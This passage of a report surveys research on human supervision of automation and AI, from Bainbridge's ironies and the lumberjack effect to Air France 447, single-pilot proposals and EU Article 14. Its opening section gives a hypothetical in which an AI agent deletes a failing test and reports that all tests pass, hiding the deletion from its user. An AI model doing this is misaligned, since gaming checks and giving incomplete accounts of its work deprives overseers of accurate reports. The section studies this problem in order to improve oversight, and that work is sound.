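People also supervise AI agents that do computer work such as writing code or searching for information. One person can start several and check on each in turn, so the same arithmetic applies. If an agent works alone for two hours and its user needs 20 minutes to check the result and give it new work, the fan-out is seven. If the user only skims the result for two minutes, it rises to 61. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the checking, so careless supervision makes it seem that one person can handle more agents.

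Neglect time is also harder to judge for software agents. A drone that drifts off course shows up on a map, but an agent can make a wrong assumption in its first few minutes and then produce hours of plausible work based on it. METR's time horizons, described earlier, don't measure how long a user can safely leave an agent alone, since an agent fails about half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon.

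Regular updates may not solve this problem. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a person and an agent can share an understanding of the situation while the person loses real oversight. Theories of teamwork usually assume that teammates who regularly update each other will correct their misunderstandings. Lou and colleagues think this may fail with AI agents because an agent can change its plan partway through a task, its fluent explanations can hide weak evidence, and a software update or its stored memory can change its behaviour between tasks.

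Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an error in a payment program, and they agree on a plan. The agent finds that one test keeps failing, decides the test is out of date and removes it. It then reports that all the tests pass. This is true, and the user and agent now have the same understanding of the results, but the user doesn't know that the agent removed a test, which was its most important decision. More reports like this would make the user more confident without revealing the removal.

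Lou and colleagues present an argument and a research agenda, not measurements, and they consider one person working with one agent. People can also change plans or give misleading reports, but Lou and colleagues think shared norms and accountability limit this more in people than in AI. Software agents have an advantage over vehicles because a user can often pause them or undo their work. This helps only if the user notices a mistake, and each agent gets less of the user's attention when several are running.

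Researchers could check the argument with a freeze test, pausing the work to ask users what each agent had changed, why, and what it would do next. If users approved most of the work but could not answer these questions, their approval would be poor evidence of oversight.

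## Monitoring automation and taking over when it fails

A person who supervises automation usually has little to do until it fails, when they suddenly have a great deal to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement tends to go wrong. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but her paper has also shaped much of the later research on cockpits and cars.

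### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which tend to be unusual and difficult. Bainbridge called this an irony. *The ironies of human factors* explains that she meant a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it.

Supervisors also lose practice at the manual control they would need if the automation failed. When experienced plant operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the process settles. Beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. This sense of timing fades without use, so a skilled operator who has spent years watching a computer may control the plant like a beginner. When the computer hands over control, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs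 more skill than usual. An out-of-practice operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators also need time to build up knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer immediately doesn't have that time and must act on whatever the displays show at that moment.

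Bainbridge called monitoring automation "an impossible task". People are poor at watching for rare events, as Mackworth's wartime research had shown. They also can't check a computer's decisions step by step when it decides faster than they can and weighs more factors, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault while it is still small. For example, an autopilot may keep an aircraft level by compensating for ice on one wing, and disconnect only when it can no longer compensate.

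Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of intervening. She had few measurements to support this argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of it on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning skills were mostly intact, even in those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation normally does, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge seems to have been more right about thinking skills than about manual ones, at least for pilots who had learned to fly by hand first.

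### Complacency and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency, or checking automation too rarely, affects performance. The study tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 volunteers aged 19 to 43, describes the method in detail.

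The volunteers did three tasks at once on a personal computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The program corrected most of them, and the volunteers had ten seconds to catch each of the others.

| Group | Faults the program caught, out of 16 | Faults left for the volunteer |
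|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

Volunteers whose program varied in how well it performed soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose program performed steadily caught far fewer, and whether that program was good or poor made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who see steady performance form an early opinion of the automation and stop revising it. In the last 20 minutes, the program stopped working altogether. The volunteers who had seen steady performance then improved, but they did not catch up with the others.

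In the 1993 experiments, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the program was. So they could notice the failures, and missed them when they had other tasks because the joystick and fuel tanks competed for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, likewise found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once.

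"Complacency" may be an unfair name for some of this. The experimenters had told the volunteers to concentrate on the other two tasks, and someone who follows that instruction will miss some faults. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault is not enough to show complacency, because even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show it, researchers have to compare how often people check a gauge with how often they should, which in Senders's terms is seldom if the gauge rarely needs attention.

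Laboratory automation also fails far more often than the automation airlines use. Even the more reliable program in this experiment missed a fault every five minutes. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so a study with many failures may underestimate how badly people respond to a failure that happens only once in years of work.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. It blamed both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against complacency in safety drivers monitoring a car that usually drove well.

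### Watching without understanding

A supervisor can look at the right display and still understand the situation poorly. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much of the decision the program handled, then made it fail.

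People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, which is the out-of-the-loop problem. Full automation harmed comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels, but not perception, so people had seen the information but had not worked out what it meant. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route compares the options and remembers why one is better, while someone who watches a program choose can skip the comparison. People who kept more control over the decision lost less awareness.

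Making people look at a display more often may cure complacency, but it won't help much if they look without thinking about what they see. Bainbridge gave the example of operators who have to log readings to stay alert, but can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

By 2014, researchers had run enough experiments to examine whether these costs grow with the degree of automation. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few had reported effect sizes, so for each experiment the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

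Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. They count the pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a better result, subtract the pairs in which it went with a worse one, and divide by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. An experiment that compares three degrees of automation has three pairs. If more automation went with a better result in all three, tau is 1. If it went with a better result in two and a worse one in the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If it went with a worse result in all three, tau is −1.

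| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people and machines together did better while everything worked, but people did worse when they had to take over. People also tended to have lower awareness and a lower workload. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares this pattern to felling trees, and researchers call it the lumberjack effect.

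Tau measures how consistently results point in one direction, not their size, so a value of 0.51 doesn't mean that performance improved by 51%. An experiment in which more automation saved one second every time could have as high a tau as one in which it saved a minute. The team also counted statistically non-significant differences as ties, which pulls tau towards zero in small experiments.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The routine benefit is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in awareness was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the team tested only for a fall. Testing for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.1, which most researchers would not count as significant. Five of the eleven experiments found lower awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher awareness. The team advised caution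 about the awareness result.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Increasing automation seemed to do the most harm when it went from analysing information to choosing actions, the second and third of the four stages described earlier. In the fuel example, a computer that warns that the left tank will reach its limit in 30 seconds is analysing information. The pilot must still decide which pump to switch on, which requires thinking about how the tanks connect. If the computer recommends a pump, the pilot can follow the recommendation without thinking about the connections. If the computer later fails, the pilot may know the fuel level but not what to do about it.

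Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on the two sides of this boundary. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, versus 0.51 and −0.34 for all the experiments. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

The explanation is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found. But the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured performance after a failure. The result is a good reason to test the boundary further, but it is too little evidence for a general law.

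### The dispute over expert operators

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four experiments used anyone else, and that one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Awareness did not fall with more automation in any of the three that measured it. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists a series of simulator studies going back to 1997 that had led them to doubt predictions of such a fall.

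In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a plant's control room. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of computer help. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. Further disturbances, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve matter again, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak.

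Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Workload and the crews' handling of the fault did not change significantly.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main objection was that the automation had never failed. The valve broke, but the computer guiding the crew through the procedures kept working. A better guide might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the guide itself gives wrong advice or goes blank.

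They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators had rated how important various plant readings were, and the experimenters had compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and only knowing whether it is open is awareness of the current state. They further objected that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators had reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

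Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the test much more statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or performance. They also thought it unfair to hold their awareness measure to a strict standard when the 2014 meta-analysis had included indirect signs of awareness, such as operators' errors.

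*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), also by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that researchers' definitions of automation failure are either too narrow or too broad. In most experiments the automation stops or makes an unexplained mistake. In several aviation accidents, including the two 737 MAX crashes, the automation did what it was programmed to do, but with bad data from a sensor. A pilot in that position has to discover that the automation is still running but doing the wrong thing, which is quite different from noticing that it has switched off.

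Fifteen commentaries followed. Mica Endsley agreed that the stuck valve was a realistic test, but sided with Wickens on the other objections. She added, among others, that every scenario included a stuck valve, so it can hardly have surprised the operators after the first. She also cited 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and attributed 58% of them to pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. These cases show that experts can have these problems too, but not how often they cope. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, also doubted the awareness measure and thought the operators' own complaints deserved more weight.

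In their reply to the commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson said that crews had varied widely in whether and when they found the right valve, so the task had not become routine. They also found wide agreement that experiments need more realistic failures. One commentary had reviewed 164 driving studies and found only two in which the failure came from how the system's parts interacted. Their research programme in Norway has since turned to such failures in simulated nuclear plants, including some where the automation hides a fault or two automatic systems work against each other.

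The nuclear study is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect because the support system never failed. But evidence that the effect holds for experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. For now, the effect is reasonably well supported for people with a few hours' training but uncertain for people with years of it. Many drivers of partly automated cars are in the first group when it comes to using the automation.

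### How long a takeover takes

A person who takes over has to notice that they are needed, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. Researchers have measured these steps most thoroughly in driving simulators, usually by sounding an alarm and timing how long the driver takes to brake or steer.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet and when the situation was less urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied non-urgent takeovers, in which drivers could choose when to take control. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 for those reading, but individual times ranged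 from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car maker who planned for the average would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

These figures measure when drivers act, which can be before they understand the situation. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic 1 to 20 seconds long, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers take even longer to regain control of the car. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again.

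| What the driver has achieved | Seconds | Distance at 70 miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First action, average of 129 studies | 2.7 | 85 metres |
| Taking control without urgency, watching the road | 4.6 | 140 metres |
| Taking control without urgency, reading | 6.1 | 190 metres |
| Knowing where the other cars are | 7–12 | 220–375 metres |
| Judging their speeds | 20 or more | 625 metres or more |
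| Steering steadily | 35–40 | 1,100–1,250 metres |

The times come from different experiments, so they don't form a single sequence. But they suggest that a driver who brakes or swerves within three seconds often does so without knowing what is in the next lane. Gold and colleagues found signs of this in 2013, when they gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

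All of these times are measured from an alarm. If the automation fails without one, as in Tempe, the driver first has to notice the problem unaided, and there is no upper limit on how long that can take.

Whether drivers notice depends largely on what else they are doing. De Winter and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found that highly automated driving can improve awareness if people use their spare attention to watch the road, but reduces it if they turn to something else. Most people turn to something else when they can, and drivers of highly automated cars completed about two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as people driving by hand. People in the complacency experiments also monitored well until they had another task. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, draw a similar lesson from aviation, where automation sometimes made it harder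 for pilots to pay attention and was often the source of the distraction.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs airspeed readings to work, so it disconnected, and two copilots had to take over at 35,000 feet, at night, near storms. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier.

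| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A copilot says he has the controls |
| 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 97 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 100 | The stall warning stops, though the aircraft is still stalled |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilots noticed the disconnection immediately, and one of them acted almost at once, but they did not first understand the situation. The aircraft had been flying normally, and the procedure for lost airspeed was essentially to hold a known nose angle and engine power. Instead, the copilot pulled the nose up while making large corrections to keep the wings level, much like Bainbridge's operator who has become a beginner again. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings had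 been wrong for about a minute at most, so the original fault was gone long before the crash.

The warnings then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could restore valid readings and set the warning off again. The captain arrived in the middle of this without knowing how it had begun. None of the three pilots said that the aircraft had stalled.

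According to the BEA, neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The BEA also pointed to surprise, the way the warnings worked, and guidance symbols on the displays that may have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. The accident closely fits Bainbridge's account. The automation did the routine flying and disconnected in a situation the pilots had hardly practised, so they had to take over without time to work out what was happening.

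Other crews have lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so this case isn't evidence that takeovers usually go this way. The Qantas crew described earlier also faced a confusing failure, but their autopilot kept flying and they had far more time.

### When the automation does more as the work gets harder

People hand more of the work to automation as it gets more complex, as Homola's participants did when traffic grew. If awareness falls as automation does more, supervisors will understand least in the most complex situations. Whether that makes the whole arrangement less safe depends on three quantities: the share of cases the automation gets wrong (f), the share of those errors the supervisor catches (c), and the share of cases that a person working without the automation would get wrong (m). If all errors are equally serious and the supervisor never overrules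 a correct decision, automation with a supervisor makes fewer errors when

f × (1 − c) < m

High traffic volume raises m steeply. At triple traffic in Homola's study, the software did so much better than people working without its suggestions that it would still have far outperformed them if its supervisor had caught none of its errors.

Unfamiliar cases can reverse the result, because they raise f. Suppose the automation gets 60% of such cases wrong, and a person working alone would get 40% wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the automation's errors reduces the error rate to 30%, which is better than either alone. A supervisor who has lost track of the situation and catches only a fifth of them reduces it to 48%, which is worse than having no automation. The supervisor's grasp of the situation therefore matters most in cases the designers did not foresee, and testing only familiar cases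 will not reveal that it has weakened.

The speed of a failure limits how much even a good supervisor can contribute. If an error causes harm within three seconds, c will be close to zero, however well the person understands the situation. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

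When automation fails completely, the supervisor has to do everything, which isn't possible if there is more work than a person can handle by hand. At triple traffic in Homola's study, a controller who needed two minutes to understand the situation would by then have four or five new conflicts to resolve. Being alert would not solve this, because the participants could not keep up even when they had been resolving the conflicts themselves from the start.

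The value of m also changes over time. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand and relied on skills that their successors would not have. As those skills disappear, people make more mistakes when working without automation, so the automation looks better by comparison even if it has not improved. Losing those skills also makes people less able to take over when the automation fails.

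## Interfaces, crew sizes and laws meant to keep people in charge

Designers can help supervisors keep track of automation by showing them more of what it does or by giving them back some of the work. Regulators can require a second person on duty, or require that someone be able to overrule the machine. Tests of these remedies have given mixed results.

### Displays that explain the automation

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Such a display should help most with comprehension, the level of awareness that full automation harmed in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

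Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a test by Fitri Trapsilawati of 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to resolve conflicts, and its advice was always good until it sent one aircraft into another's path. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes it hard to see whether a climb is safe. Half the participants also had a side view showing altitudes. They coped much better than the others with the aid's first failure and scored higher on a freeze test of awareness. They also did slightly better when the aid was right.

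Another option is to automate less. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, people steered by hand, followed a line on the screen that showed the best path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After six trials without a fault, the line led straight into a table. People with the autopilot did worst on this trial, although they had done best on the normal ones. People who steered along the line themselves got some of the autopilot's benefit on normal trials, and did only a little worse than those without the line when it was wrong. This fits the 2014 meta-analysis.

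Wickens hopes that a good display can remove the harm caused by failures while keeping the benefits of high automation, an outcome he calls a "free lunch". Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found signs of better awareness and performance, with no increase in workload.

### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the operator has too much to do and hands some back when the operator has too little. With most current systems, pilots have to make these changes themselves, which adds to their work when they are busiest.

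Temporarily handing an automated task back to people can restore their attention. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simple simulation while a program monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, people caught few of the program's failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more of the program's failures after it took over again.

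Few studies have tried adaptive automation in aviation. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues reviewed ten years of research for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024). Of the 133 articles left after screening, only 13 had applied adaptive automation to an aviation task. The systems were too different to compare directly, so the team used its own judgement to draw ten recommendations. These include adjusting the automation to the pilot's mental state, keeping manual control available and making displays simple.

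The laboratory then tested transparency together with another common recommendation, letting the operator approve each handover. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, reports the results for 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators tracked a moving target, managed fuel, answered radio calls and responded to warning lights, all at once. Software estimated their workload from the tasks they were doing, because signals such as heart rate are still too noisy to control automation reliably.

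When the estimate got too high, the software either suggested automating a task or took it over without asking. When the estimate got too low, the software either suggested that the aviator take a task back or handed one back without asking. In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered these changes, and gave the aviators some control over them. Each aviator did one session with each of the four combinations: suggested or automatic changes, with or without the panel.

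| Average score | No panel, software decides | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, software decides | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

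Aviators who made the decision themselves had clearly better comprehension but somewhat lower perception scores. Part of the gain in comprehension may come from memory, since one question was which tasks had been automated, and people are more likely to remember choices they made themselves.

The aviators also looked at the automated fuel task about half as much when they controlled the handovers. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but it could also be complacency, because the experimenters set the automation to score only about 80% on that task.

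Vogl and colleagues' published averages support only one of their conclusions about the panel, that it reduced comprehension. They also conclude that it raised workload and reduced projection, and they recommend hiding such panels during normal operations. But projection scores were about twice as high with the panel, and aviators rated their workload about the same. The only workload measures that changed significantly were the scores for multitasking and for responding to warning lights, and both were better with the panel. Unless the averages contain an error, this experiment is weak evidence for hiding the panel.

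The panel also differed from the side view in Trapsilawati's test, which showed controllers the traffic they needed to check the aid's advice. The Army's panel gave the software's reasons for taking over a task, which doesn't help anyone notice that the software is doing the task badly. A display meant to help people catch errors should show them the evidence they would need to make the decision themselves. The touch cues in the Cranfield study showed that some of that evidence can be presented without taking up screen space.

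### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small, about 0.23 standard deviations.

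People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of a gain, but few of the experiments covered them. Explaining the AI's answers or showing how confident it was made no significant difference.

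A competent supervisor can make a good machine's results worse. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. Its supervisor corrects 40 of the 100 errors but also overrules 45 (5%) of the correct answers, so together they get 895 right. If the machine improves to 990, correcting 40% of its errors gains only four cases, and wrongly overruling just 0.5% of its correct answers loses about five. As machines improve, supervisors therefore have to become much more selective about overruling them.

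Studies of language models in medicine have found a similar problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only their normal references. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In a larger study, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the models identified one in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used other sources. Model users often left out details the model needed or failed to pick the right answer from its suggestions.

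Dividing up the work can be more effective than having a person review everything. Two radiologists normally read every breast screening scan in Sweden. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest. According to results published in 2025, this arrangement found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that radiologists using AI can outperform radiologists alone, but it did not test whether they outperform the AI alone.

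### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combine interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. (The abbreviations stand for "extended minimum-crew operations", with one pilot during cruise, and "single-pilot operations", with one for the whole flight.)

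Under existing rules, a pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to wake up before taking control. The proposed solo periods would last two to two and a half hours. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment on sleep found no effect on the crews' performance, but few pilots took part.

Crews reported trouble working as a team again after an emergency cut the rest period short. In the experiment on failures, most participants found it hard to follow the rule that a pilot who has just woken up must wait before helping, especially if that pilot was the captain. Some emergencies, such as the one on Air France 447, also leave no time to wait.

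EASA concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" cannot be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. Its main concerns were detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. This conclusion does not show how much more dangerous flying with one pilot would be. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support the crew during handovers, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work.

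EASA warns in a safety bulletin that if a lone pilot becomes incapacitated, the flight may go unmonitored for a long time, even with modern avionics. In February 2024, the copilot of a Lufthansa A321 flying to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and for about ten minutes nobody was in control. Nobody was hurt. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady but could not detect that the copilot was unconscious.

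EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology first proves beneficial with two-person crews. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes this to mean that the idea of smaller crews has stalled for now. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is also preparing more specific requirements for AI.

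On 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload in an emergency and can take over from each other. These are real benefits, though the unions are also protecting jobs. In a poll ALPA commissioned, 73% of respondents said they would never feel comfortable flying without two pilots on the flight deck, but the poll measured public opinion, not safety.

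Smaller aircraft have different rules, and many private jets legally fly with one pilot. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly certain older Cessna Citation jets alone, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the agency was open to restoring such flights through a new approval process (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). The dispute is mainly about training, so it offers little guidance on whether automation can replace an airline pilot.

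### Automatic landing in an emergency

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can land some small aircraft if a lone pilot collapses. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. It chooses a runway based on factors such as weather, fuel and terrain, and broadcasts the plan over the radio in a synthetic voice. After landing, it brakes and shuts down the engines.

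Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system activated automatically. According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly. They left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. It landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver.

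The system flew well but wrongly announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator also called it all-or-nothing, meaning that the pilots could not take over other tasks while keeping its help with flying. One landing is good evidence that the system can work, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

Like automatic ground-collision avoidance, Autoland performs a narrow task and doesn't need a person to take over at the last moment. Airliners can already land themselves at suitable runways, but their pilots choose the airport, set up the approach and monitor it. An airliner system that did these tasks too would guard against the danger of a pilot collapsing, but it would not replace the second pilot who notices that the first has misread an instruction.

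### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Aircraft and cars have their own EU safety rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing rules on AI for them.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

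- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two qualified people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

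These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The requirement about automation bias may achieve little if organisations meet it only by warning people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Seeing automation fail may help more. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner and colleagues let some participants see an automated aid make mistakes during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not thoroughly enough.

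### Whether people can do what the rules assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they assign people tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people used an algorithm to help predict whether defendants would reoffend or borrowers would repay. They could not accurately judge how good the algorithm's predictions were, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better.

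Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person. Green would require agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

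Others reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A tired or distracted overseer may lack control over their actions, and one whose employer rewards speed may lack the right intentions. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, also stress knowledge and the power to intervene, and add that a transparent display provides only the knowledge.

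Green's evidence does not rule this out, because people in many of the experiments had little experience and no information that the algorithm lacked. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a caseworker who can phone the applicant, may learn something that isn't in the algorithm's data, but they need time to do so. A caseworker who reviews 200 automated decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is rarely enough to call anyone.

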